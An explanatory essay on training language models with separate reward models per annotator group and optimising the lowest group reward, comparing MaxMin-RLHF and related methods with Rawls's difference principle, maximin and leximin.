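# Rawls's difference principle and max-min over group rewards in training AI on human preferences

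## How group rewards are learned and what Rawls proposed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give replies that people prefer. Developers repeatedly ask people to choose between two replies, fit a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Most developers fit one reward model to everybody's choices. Some researchers have proposed fitting one for each group of people, and then training the language model to raise whichever group's score is lowest.

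Writers on AI often call this group-by-group approach Rawlsian. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the American political philosopher John Rawls (1999) argued that social and economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society. He called this the difference principle. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which presents the best-known version of the training method, does not cite Rawls and instead credits an "Egalitarian rule" taken from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen.

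### From people's choices to a trained model

RLHF starts with a language model that can already answer questions. The model assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt, and in reinforcement learning a rule of this kind is called a policy. Training changes the policy by making some replies more likely and others less likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method as part of "post-training", the series of stages that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Developers now also train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics. RLHF is used mostly where no such check exists, for style and for preferences that people find hard to put into words. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, still describes it as the dominant way of training on human judgements, though closely related methods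 that skip the separate reward model are becoming more common.

Annotators, usually paid workers, provide the data. An annotator sees a prompt with two replies and picks the better one. The prompt might ask for a film review, with reply A long and enthusiastic and reply B short and flat. According to Lambert, this step covered about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard.

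The developers then fit the reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, r. To connect these numbers with people's choices they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability of choosing A over B = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If the two replies have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of being picked. A lead of one point for A gives a 73 per cent chance that an annotator picks A, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding ten points to every reply's score would leave every prediction the same, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own.

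In the last step the language model writes replies to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the replies that scored well. The full goal has two parts:

maximise: expected r − β × KL(policy, reference model)

The reference model is the language model as it stood before this step. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Developers choose β, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and unrestrained training tends to find replies that score well but that people dislike.

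### One reward model for people who disagree

These steps don't record who made which choice. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), the standard procedure is still to fit one reward model to pooled judgements. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out that this assumes there is a single true reward function, which people's choices reflect with some random error. If the annotators want different things, fitting one model combines their preferences by a rule that nobody openly chose.

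Chakraborty and colleagues show that the best-fitting single model predicts, for each pair of replies, the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose that 70 per cent of the choices come from a larger group whose members pick the enthusiastic review 90 per cent of the time. The other 30 per cent come from a smaller group whose members pick it 20 per cent of the time. The average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69. To predict 69 per cent, the reward model must put the enthusiastic review 0.8 points ahead. A model fitted to the smaller group alone would put the short review ahead by about 1.4 points, so the pooled model ranks the two replies in the wrong order for that group.

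Reinforcement learning can then widen the gap. Suppose a policy can write only these two reviews, and the reference model gives each an even chance. With β at 1, the best policy under the formula above writes the enthusiastic review 69 per cent of the time, which matches the split in the data. With β at 0.1, it writes that review more than 99.9 per cent of the time, even though the smaller group, which prefers the other review, supplied almost a third of the choices.

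The average depends on how consistently each group chooses as well as on its size. If the larger group were nearly indifferent and picked the enthusiastic review only 55 per cent of the time, while the smaller group picked the short one 90 per cent of the time, the average would fall to about 0.42 and the pooled model would favour the short review. So the majority prevails when both groups are about equally consistent. Developers can also settle disagreements by majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, an option that Coyne lists. The model then learns which reply won but not how close the vote was.

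Chakraborty and colleagues tested the pooled method on IMDB film reviews. Their majority group wanted positive reviews and cared little about length. Their minority group wanted short reviews and was indifferent to sentiment. After training on the pooled choices, the model wrote highly positive text and ignored the wish for brevity, even though a short, positive review would have suited both groups. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the distance between the pooled reward model and the one that would fit a given group. The bound rises as the group's share of the data falls and as its choices become more distinctive. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) likewise conclude in *SharedRep-RLHF* that a single reward model favours dominant groups without anyone intending it.

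Whether this is a defect depends on the annotators' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Annotators may be extending the developers' own judgement to new cases, and then their disagreement is mostly noise that developers have reason to average away. They may be giving evidence of what a community thinks, in which case developers want to capture the spread of opinion. Or they may speak for the public with some authority of their own, and then the method of combining their choices raises questions of fairness. The proposal to treat groups separately makes most sense when annotators have the second or third role.

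Under that proposal, developers apply the Bradley–Terry formula to each group's choices separately to get one reward model per group. If the data do not show who belongs to which group, the MaxMin-RLHF algorithm infers it from patterns of choice. A policy's group rewards are its expected scores from each of these reward models. The max-min objective is to find the policy whose lowest group reward is as high as possible. Suppose one policy earns group rewards of 8 and 2 and another earns 5 and 4. The second policy ranks higher under the max-min objective, because its lowest reward is 4 rather than 2. The first would rank higher under an average that weighted the groups 70 to 30, by 6.2 to 4.7. Both calculations assume that a point is worth the same on both groups' scales.

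### Rawls's two principles

Rawls, by contrast, was writing about what he calls the basic structure of society, meaning its main political, economic and social institutions taken together. These include the constitution, property law, the organisation of the economy and the family. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he focuses on these institutions because social cooperation requires them and because they profoundly influence people's circumstances, aims, characters and prospects.

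To work out fair principles for the basic structure, Rawls asks what people would agree to in an imagined situation, the original position. The parties do not know their class, their natural talents, or even their values and aims, so none of them can tailor the principles to suit themselves. Rawls calls this restriction the veil of ignorance.

He argues that the parties would choose two principles, which he states in their final form in §46 of *A Theory of Justice*. The first gives everyone the same right to the fullest set of basic liberties that all can enjoy together, including freedom of speech and conscience, the vote, and freedom from arbitrary arrest. The second allows social and economic inequalities on two conditions. They must attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and, under the difference principle, they must bring the greatest benefit to the least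 advantaged.

Rawls ranks these demands. Liberty comes first, fair equality of opportunity comes second, and the difference principle applies only within the limits set by the first two. A society may not trade away basic liberties for a higher income, even if the poorest would gain. All three demands take precedence over efficiency and the total sum of advantages.

In §15, Rawls identifies the least advantaged by comparing people's primary goods, and he rejects satisfaction or happiness as the measure. Primary goods are the things citizens need whatever their aims: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. An index combines these into one measure of what a person can expect. Once the prior principles hold, liberties and fair opportunities are equal for everyone, so the index mainly has to compare income, wealth and the powers that go with positions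 of authority.

Rawls compares social positions rather than named individuals. A social position is a place in society, such as an income class, and he judges it by the life prospects of its typical occupant. In his example in §13, people who start life in the entrepreneurial class can expect more than those who start among unskilled workers. The difference principle allows this gap only if narrowing it would make the unskilled workers even worse off. That could happen if the hope of high returns leads entrepreneurs to do things that improve the workers' prospects.

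### Four rankings with a common shape

The words "maximin" and "max-min" cover several ideas that are easy to run together. The oldest of them in this discussion is a rule for decisions under uncertainty, which Rawls illustrates in §26 with these figures:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Row 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Row 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

In Rawls's example, the rows are three decisions open to one person, the columns are possible circumstances, and the numbers are gains or losses in hundreds of dollars. Under the maximin rule, the person picks the decision whose worst outcome is best. That is row 3, where the worst outcome is a gain of 500 dollars. The choice does not depend on how likely each circumstance is.

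The same figures can also describe a different problem, in which the rows are three ways of distributing something and the columns are three people. The maximin equity criterion ranks the distributions by how the worst-off person does in each, and it also puts row 3 first. In either problem, changing the 14 in row 2 to 1,400 would not change the result. But in the decision problem one person faces three possible futures, while in the distribution problem three people each live with what they get. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, uses the two names to mark this difference and insists that the criterion and the rule are "two very different things".

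The equity criterion sometimes produces ties. For example, distributions of 5, 6 and 8 and of 5, 7 and 7 both leave the worst-off person with 5. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second worst off, then the third, and so on, so it ranks 5, 7 and 7 higher. Rawls describes a principle like this in §13, citing Sen, but he expects actual societies to have little need of it and keeps to the simpler version.

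Like the equity criterion, the difference principle and the max-min objective rank alternatives by their lowest entry. The table below shows how the four differ in other respects.

| | What is ranked | What is measured | Whose minimum counts | What the ranking is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin rule | Options open to one chooser | The chooser's gain or loss in each possible circumstance | The chooser's own, in the worst circumstance | Choosing under uncertainty |
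| Maximin equity criterion | Distributions among several people | How well off each person is, on whatever scale is in use | The worst-off person's | Judging which distribution is fairer |
| Difference principle | Forms of the basic structure that already secure equal liberties and fair opportunity | Expected share of primary goods over a life | That of the typical occupant of the least advantaged social position | Deciding which social and economic inequalities are just |
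| Max-min objective | Policies, meaning possible versions of one language model | Expected score from a reward model fitted to a group's choices | That of the group with the lowest group reward | Training one model for groups that disagree |

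## How max-min training works and what tests have found

MaxMin-RLHF has two stages. Developers first sort the annotators into groups and fit a reward model to each group's choices. They then train the language model in small steps. Before each step, they check which group's reward is lowest and use that group's reward model for the update. Later researchers have tried the method on very small groups, developed versions without reward models, and compared taking the minimum with other ways of combining group rewards.

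### Sorting annotators and training for the lowest group

Preference data may record who made each choice without recording which annotators share a taste. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore find the groups by expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for fitting several models to data when nobody knows which model each piece of data belongs to. Developers fix the number of groups in advance and start with a rough reward model for each. The procedure then repeats two steps:

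1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that annotator's recorded choices.
2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the annotators now assigned to it.

Suppose an annotator has made three choices. One reward model gives those choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The product is 0.504 for the first model and 0.06 for the second, so the procedure assigns the annotator to the first model's group. It ends when the assignments stop changing, with each annotator in only one group.

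With the reward models in place, the training goal is:

maximise over policies: (lowest group reward) − β × KL(policy, reference model)

The KL penalty is the same as in ordinary RLHF. It depends only on the policy, so it doesn't affect which group has the lowest reward.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a language model, so the algorithm approximates a solution in a loop. The current policy writes replies to a batch of prompts, and every group's reward model scores them. The algorithm picks the group with the lowest average score and makes one update to raise that group's reward. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. It then repeats these steps with a new batch. If the average rewards for two groups are 5 and 4, the next update uses only the second group's reward model. If that update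 changes them to 4.6 and 4.8, the following update uses only the first group's.

The "Egalitarian rule" behind this objective comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the rule to the 2017 edition of Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. They write that under the rule, society should maximise the minimum utility of all individuals, though their own method takes the minimum over groups. Mukherjee and colleagues, who build on the method, also credit Sen and do not cite Rawls.

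### What the theorem establishes

The case for the method begins with a theorem about ordinary training with one pooled reward model. Chakraborty and colleagues compare two policies from a single group's point of view: the policy that pooled training produces, and the policy that developers would get by training for that group alone. The group's loss is the difference between the two, measured by the group's own reward model with the KL penalty included. The theorem puts a floor under this loss:

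group's loss ≥ C × ε × (1 − the group's share of the data)

ε measures how far the group's choices differ from everyone else's, and C collects several constants, including β. Like the bound on reward models described earlier, the floor rises as the group's share shrinks. In a population split 80 to 20, it is four times as high for the smaller group as for an equally distinctive larger one. The effect of size is limited, since cutting a group's share from 50 per cent to 1 per cent raises the last factor from 0.5 to 0.99, which only about doubles the floor. The last step of the proof mistakenly squares the distance between two reward models without squaring the bound on that distance. Correcting this lowers the floor, but the floor still rises as the group's share shrinks.

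Chakraborty and colleagues call the theorem an impossibility result. It gives a reason to distrust pooled training, but less support for the max-min objective in particular. The benchmark is a policy made for one group alone, so if two groups' ideal policies differ, any single policy, including a max-min policy, must fall short for at least one of them. The theorem does not establish how much better a max-min policy would do for the smaller group, or what the larger group would give up.

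### Tests on simulated tastes

The evidence for max-min itself comes from experiments, the smaller of which is the film review test described earlier, where pooled training produced positive but wordy text. The model was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the annotators were simulated. The larger group's choices, which made up 80 per cent of the data, came from a sentiment classifier, and the smaller group's came from a length count. Max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. Because the two groups' preferences are compatible, this experiment does not test what happens when helping one group leaves the other worse off.

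The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and three pairs of groups with opposing preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, using a one-line description of what each group liked. In the first pair, one group wanted answers that a primary school pupil could follow, and the other wanted answers that only a doctoral student in the field could understand. In the second, one group preferred concise answers and the other thorough ones. In the third, one preferred friendly, witty answers and the other unfriendly ones. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The sorting procedure placed every user in the right group by its fourth round.

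Chakraborty and colleagues first tested how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices as one group came to outnumber the other. On the pupil and doctoral student pair, with equal numbers, the model correctly predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second by two to one, accuracy for the second fell to 48.8%, slightly worse than chance. It fell less after that, to 45.2% at six to one and 42% at ten to one. Accuracy for the larger group stayed between 71.6% and 72.8% at these ratios.

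They then trained policies and asked GPT-4 to compare each policy's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained policy won, with a slash between the two groups' figures. A figure of 50 would mean training had made no difference for that group.

| Tastes | Max-min | One reward model, 1:1 | One reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil / doctoral student | 57.50 / 60.00 | 56.00 / 51.97 | 55.11 / 45.08 |
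| Concise / thorough | 54.50 / 56.00 | 53.73 / 54.00 | 53.96 / 45.98 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.78 / 55.56 | 55.85 / 52.62 | 56.00 / 45.00 |

When the groups were split ten to one, single-reward training left the smaller group worse off than no training. Max-min training gave both groups win rates above 50% on every pair, with no visible loss for the larger group. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe the users behind the max-min reward models as evenly split, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison. Max-min beats it by eight points for the doctoral student group, and by two or three for the second group in the other two pairs. The win rates are based on only 50 prompts, so gaps of two or three points are weak evidence. GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the results.

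The experiments also don't show how much training on the lowest reward contributes by itself. MaxMin-RLHF both fits a separate reward model to each group and trains on the lowest reward, while every comparison policy in the table used a single reward model. Chakraborty and colleagues could have measured the minimum's contribution by also training a policy on the average of the separate group rewards.

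Some evidence suggests that a good part of the gain comes from using separate reward models. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated three groups of 20 raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. One pooled reward model predicted 41.2 and 40.3 per cent of the choices of the two groups it served worst. Separate models raised these figures to 68.8 and 73.1 per cent, and accuracy for the best-served group also rose, from 56.2 to 63.5 per cent. The study was small, with 971 comparisons, and it trained no policy, so it is not evidence against maximising the minimum reward. It does show that the worst-served groups can gain a lot without it. Sorting raters into groups was also harder than in the Tulu2 experiment. Gopinadh and colleagues clustered raters by the content of the answers they preferred,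 and the resulting clusters only partly matched the true groups, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

In all these language experiments, a group is a set of simulated users who like the same style of answer. Chakraborty and colleagues cite differences in race, ethnicity, age and gender as motivation for their work, but their data don't include users' income, education, health or legal standing. A user who prefers doctoral-level answers may well be better off than one who needs simple ones. The paper's appendix adds a toy navigation problem in which a government vehicle delivers goods to two groups, but the algorithm uses the groups' preferences about the vehicle's path and has no measure of what either group already owns.

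### Training for the worst group without reward models

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the worst-group idea to a simpler kind of training. Their starting point was direct preference optimisation, which dispenses with the separate reward model. It relies on a mathematical link between a reward and the policy that best serves it under the KL penalty. Given the policy, one can work backwards to the reward:

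r = β × log(policy's probability of the reply / reference model's probability) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels when they are compared. Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of reply A and halved that of reply B. The implied reward for A is then about 1.39 points higher than for B, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 80 per cent chance that an annotator picks A. Developers adjust the policy directly until its implied rewards predict the recorded choices well. The loss is a penalty that grows as the implied rewards give less probability to those choices.

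Ramesh and colleagues calculate this loss for each group and train the policy to make the largest group loss as small as possible. Their algorithm gives each group a weight. When a group's data produce a high loss, its weight rises, and its later examples change the policy more. The weights depend on losses accumulated throughout training, so one bad batch does not let a single group dominate the updates. The algorithm also scales the updates so that groups don't lose influence just because they have little data.

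Their method differs from MaxMin-RLHF in two ways that affect what "worst" means. First, it compares prediction error across groups, so the worst group is the one whose choices the model predicts least well. A group might be the worst because the model neglects it or because its members choose inconsistently. Second, the prompt includes the group's identity, such as the name of a country, so the model can answer the same question differently for different groups.

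Ramesh and colleagues prove that when the prompt names the group and the rewards are taken as given, replacing the average group reward with the minimum does not change the best policy. A sufficiently flexible policy can give each group its own best replies, so improving replies for one group does not harm another. The researchers therefore apply the worst-case goal to how well the implied rewards fit each group's preferences. Using the minimum reward does change the best policy when groups must share replies, or when the model is too limited to serve them all well.

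Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, treating each country as a group. Their version of max-min training reduced the loss for the worst-served country, and the model's implied rewards predicted that country's preferred answers more accurately. These groups are closer to real populations than GPT-4's style preferences are, although the data are still opinions. They also warn that training only for the worst-off group may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they explore a compromise between the worst-group and average goals.

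### When the lowest group is also small

Max-min training fits a separate reward model to each group, so a small group's model has few choices to learn from. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 film review experiment, varying the smaller group's share of the data from 1 to 20 per cent. The smaller group's score under max-min training fell as its share fell. The two groups came close to parity only when that share was about 20 per cent, as it had been in the experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues.

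The cause is sampling error. According to a bound that Mukherjee and colleagues take from earlier work, the error in a group's reward model shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. In a data set of 10,000 comparisons, a group that supplied 1 per cent has 100, so its error bound is about ten times as wide as if it had supplied all 10,000. Max-min training uses this poorly fitted reward model for every update in which that group's reward is lowest.

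Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, keeps the max-min objective but changes how the reward models learn. All groups share one layer, trained on everyone's choices, that picks out a few features of a reply, such as its length or tone. Each group has its own weights on those features. A small group can therefore benefit from what other groups' choices teach the model about length, and its own data is needed only to estimate how much length matters to that group.

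Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. In the film review test, the larger group wanted short reviews, and the smaller group's score gave 70 per cent weight to positive sentiment and 30 per cent to brevity. In the mathematics test, the larger group's score was 80 per cent brevity and 20 per cent correctness. The smaller group's score was 20 per cent correctness and 80 per cent Socratic style, which means explaining through guiding questions. The table shows the smaller group's average score on the test prompts.

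| Smaller group's share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

On film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF scores higher than MaxMin-RLHF at every group share. In mathematics it scores higher at shares up to 10 per cent, but MaxMin-RLHF does better above that. MaxMin-RLHF's mathematics scores also change unevenly with group share and are lower at 5 per cent than at 1 per cent, so group size cannot be the only influence.

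Mukherjee and colleagues also trained max-min policies on the true scores instead of learned rewards. Those policies gave the smaller group 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 in mathematics, well above every figure in the table. Because the objective was the same, the shortfall comes from the learned rewards. When a max-min policy serves a small group badly, the objective may be sound but the developers' measurement of the group's preferences too poor to achieve it.

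Sampling error can also lead the algorithm to the wrong group. If two groups have nearly equal rewards, a small error in either reward model can change which one appears lowest. Mukherjee and colleagues measure the gap between groups by comparing how widely each group's ideal policy spreads its probability over different replies. The amount of data their guarantee requires for picking the right group grows with the inverse fourth power of that gap, so halving the gap requires sixteen times as much data.

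### Why aiming at the minimum can fail to raise it

The Tulu2 experiment did not compare the minimum of separate group rewards with their average, but later work on survey answers does. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) trained three small models, from Google, Meta and Alibaba, on two sets of survey questions. The groups are countries in one set and American demographic groups, such as Protestants, conservatives and people without a high school diploma, in the other. For each question, the model makes one prediction for all groups, either of the share of people choosing each answer or of the order of the answers by popularity. A group's reward, from 0 to 1, measures how close the prediction is to the group's own answers, which Srewa and colleagues estimate with another model because the surveys have gaps.

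The APPA paper compared three ways of turning the group rewards into one training signal: the average, the minimum, and its own method, APPA. APPA keeps a running score for each group and gives more weight to groups with lower scores, without letting any weight fall to zero. For two groups with running scores of 0.7 and 0.8, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. When the rewards are almost equal across groups, APPA switches to a plain average.

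The next table shows the worst-served country's score on test questions. The "before" column gives the score after ordinary training on the most common answers but before reinforcement learning.

| Task and model | Before | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting shares, Gemma-2-2B | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| Predicting shares, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.834 |
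| Predicting shares, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.809 |
| Ranking answers, Gemma-2-2B | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Ranking answers, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Ranking answers, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |

In all six rows, training on the minimum left the worst-served country with a score 0.02 to 0.06 lower than APPA did. In two rows it did no better than the plain average. When Llama learned to rank answers, training on the minimum lowered the minimum from 0.450 to 0.431. Results for the American groups are mixed. In the ranking task, training on the minimum gave the worst-served group a slightly higher score than APPA did for Llama (0.294 against 0.285) and Qwen (0.237 against 0.230). For Gemma and Qwen, none of the three methods improved on the score before reinforcement learning. Srewa and colleagues give one figure per setting without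 an error range, so the smallest differences are weak evidence, but APPA's lead on the country surveys is consistent.

By definition, no policy can have a higher minimum than the one that maximises the minimum. If another method reaches a higher minimum than max-min training, then max-min training either did not find the best policy or maximised something other than the score in the table.

Updating for a single group at a time can overshoot. In the earlier example, the policy can write only an enthusiastic review or a short one. If each group's reward is the proportion of reviews of the kind it likes, the best minimum is 0.5, with half of each. A policy that writes 45 per cent enthusiastic reviews leaves the group that likes them lowest, at 0.45. If the next update moves the policy by ten points, it writes 55 per cent enthusiastic reviews, and the other group is lowest at 0.45. The update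 after that moves it back, so the minimum stays at 0.45 however long training lasts. Smaller steps would narrow the swing, and giving both groups some weight in each update would let their effects cancel out near the middle. Ramesh and colleagues prove that their weighted algorithm converges under simplifying assumptions, but the guarantee applies to the average of the model's settings over training, not to the last version.

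Training on one group also wastes information when groups largely agree. Srewa and colleagues point out that the minimum discards every other group's reward at each step and that learning may stall once the lowest group improves. On many survey questions, moving a prediction closer to one country's answers also moves it closer to several others'. An update based on all the countries then gives a steadier signal and still helps the worst-served country. A different problem arises when a group's reward hardly changes whatever the policy does. That group can remain lowest throughout training, so every update can go to it while the others gain nothing. Both points assume that the group rewards are on comparable scales. If they are not, the algorithm may be training on the wrong group.

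The third possibility concerns when the minimum is taken. MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward over many prompts and then finds the lowest average. In Srewa and colleagues' system, a central server combines the group rewards separately for each question before updating the policy. If it takes the minimum for each question, as their description implies, its goal differs from the one in the table, which is the lowest group average over all questions. Suppose that, on two questions, one policy gives the first group 0.9 and 0.3 and the second group 0.3 and 0.9, so each group averages 0.6. Another policy gives both groups 0.5 on both questions. Taking the minimum for each question favours the second policy, by 0.5 to 0.3, although both groups do better on average under the first.

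## The view that max-min over groups applies Rawls's principle

The case for calling max-min training Rawlsian rests on a comparison between a language model and a society's institutions. Several groups share one model, just as several classes share one constitution and tax system. Whoever designs either must decide how to trade off one group's interests against another's. Rawls would choose the institutions that do most for the least advantaged. On this view, the max-min objective applies the same principle to a model.

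### Matching the method to the theory

Each part of the method has a counterpart in the theory:

| In Rawls's theory | In max-min training |
|---|---|
| A possible form of the basic structure | A policy |
| A social position | A group of annotators |
| Life prospects of its typical occupant, on the index of primary goods | Group reward, averaged over many prompts |
| The least advantaged position | The group with the lowest group reward |
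| The form of the basic structure that does most for that position | The policy with the highest minimum group reward |

A policy resembles a basic structure because both affect what every group can expect. If developers make replies shorter, people who want detail get shorter replies too, much as a change in property law alters the prospects of both landlords and tenants. Whoever chooses a policy or a basic structure therefore has to compare whole arrangements by their effects on everyone.

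Max-min training compares groups by their average reward, which is consistent with Rawls's method, though a critic might object that it ignores individuals. For example, it treats a group whose four members have rewards of 9, 9, 1 and 1 as equally well off as a group whose four members have 5 each. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes a similar formula for classifiers as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them. But *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that all of Rawls's illustrations of the difference principle also use averages, comparing the average expectations of social classes. He would still have to accept the groups used in training as the right ones.

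Under both the difference principle and max-min over groups, the worst-off group can change. Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, define the least advantaged by their place in the ranking, whoever occupies it. If a reform lifts unskilled workers above tenant farmers, the farmers become the least advantaged. The MaxMin-RLHF algorithm likewise checks which group has the lowest reward before each update.

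Both principles also allow gaps between groups to grow when the lowest group gains. The max-min objective ranks group rewards of 5 and 9 above rewards of 4 and 4, and the difference principle would do the same with shares of primary goods. Many other fairness criteria in machine learning instead require similar results across groups. In a review of the field, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) uses "Rawlsian" for methods that improve results for the worst-served group, and notes that these methods do not necessarily narrow the gaps between groups.

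The comparison extends to the original position. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* describes a chooser who knows what each group is like but not which group they will belong to. In RLHF, this would be someone choosing a policy before learning whether they want primary school answers or doctoral ones. If they cared only about the worst case, they would choose the max-min policy. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) interprets Rawls as arguing that people behind the veil of ignorance apply the maximin rule, and so agree to maximize the utility of the least well-off.

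### How economists wrote the principle

The third row of the table is the hardest to defend. Rawls's index includes things like income and opportunity, while a group reward reflects which replies people like. Long before anyone trained a language model, economists had narrowed this gap by writing the difference principle as a rule about welfare.

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen discussed "Rawls's maximin solution" as a way of ranking social states by the welfare of the worst-off person. Kenneth Arrow took a similar approach in his 1973 review of *A Theory of Justice*, but asked how anyone could know enough about other people's welfare to apply such a rule. In 1976, Peter Hammond and Steven Strasnick each published a derivation of what they called Rawls's difference principle from general conditions on social choice, with Hammond deriving the leximin version. This work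 did not commit these economists to the principle itself, and Sen doubted that people in the original position would have to choose it.

This reading persists in recent work. In *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, Mongin and Pivato (2021) first state the principle as a demand that inequalities of resources benefit the less fortunate, then restate it, "more operationally", as a maximin ranking of allocations. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) attributes to Rawls a maximin ranking of "interpersonally comparable ordinal utilities", which show whether one person is better off than another but not by how much.

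Rawls's own writing gives this view some support. In §13 he graphs the expectations of two classes against each other and draws curves that each join equally just distributions. The curves are L-shaped because giving more to the better-off class alone never makes a distribution more just. Shenoy and Martin write the rule behind these curves as max{min{x₁, x₂}}, where x₁ and x₂ are the two classes' expectations. This has the same form as the max-min objective without its KL penalty. Rawls also called the principle a "maximin criterion" in the title of his 1974 paper for economists, though he had reservations about the name.

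If the economists are right, a defender of the Rawlsian label can argue as follows:

1. The best arrangement is the one in which the worst-off group has the highest possible welfare.
2. People's choices between replies show which replies serve them better.
3. A group reward summarises those choices, so it estimates how well a policy serves the group.
4. The policy with the highest minimum group reward is therefore the best one.

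The first step assumes welfarism, the view that states of affairs should be ranked only by how well off people are in them. Rawls did not hold that view, and *What is the general Welfare?* concedes in a footnote that he applied maximin only to primary goods. The third step requires developers to compare levels of welfare between groups to find the worst-off one, but a reward model's scores have no fixed zero. Raising all of one group's scores by the same amount could therefore change which group is lowest without changing any predicted choice. The defender needs another way to put the groups on a common scale.

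### Maximin, leximin or a limit on inequality

People who accept a formula of this kind disagree about which one to use. Suppose one arrangement gives the worse-off class 2 and the better-off class 3, while another gives them 2 and 5. Maximin ranks the two equally, and leximin ranks the second higher. On another reading, inequality may grow only if the worse-off class gains from it, which rules out moving from the first arrangement to the second.

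*Love, On the Univocity of Rawls's Difference Principle* defends this stricter reading, arguing that it cannot be fair for only the best off to gain from social cooperation. It acknowledges that most scholars follow Sen and identify the principle with leximin. Rawls sets out a version of leximin in §13, but he also says repeatedly that inequalities must benefit the least advantaged, which supports the stricter reading because an extra 2 for the better-off class does nothing for them.

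How much this matters depends on how often ties occur. They are common in some fields. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024), a paper on judging search engines, reports that 83 per cent of entries in one 2021 contest tied when compared by their worst score, and so recommends leximin. Group rewards are averages over many prompts and can take any value, so exact ties between policies should be rare. The choice between maximin and leximin would then seldom change which model a developer ought to prefer.

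Shenoy and Martin propose a version that can give a different result from maximin even when there is no tie. It first removes any distribution that is not Pareto efficient, meaning that some other available distribution would make at least one class better off and none worse off. It then selects, from those that remain, the one with the smallest gap between the top and bottom classes. In the example above, this rule gives the same result as leximin, because the second arrangement makes one class better off without making the other worse off.

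With two classes, the rule always makes the same choice as maximin with leximin's tie-break. To see why, call maximin's choice A and the two-stage rule's choice B:

1. The worse-off class gets at least as much in A as in B, because maximin chose A.
2. The gap between the classes is at least as large in A as in B, because the two-stage rule chose B for its small gap.
3. The better-off class gets the worse-off class's share plus the gap, so it too gets at least as much in A as in B.
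4. If A and B were different, A would make someone better off than in B and nobody worse off. The first stage would then have discarded B.

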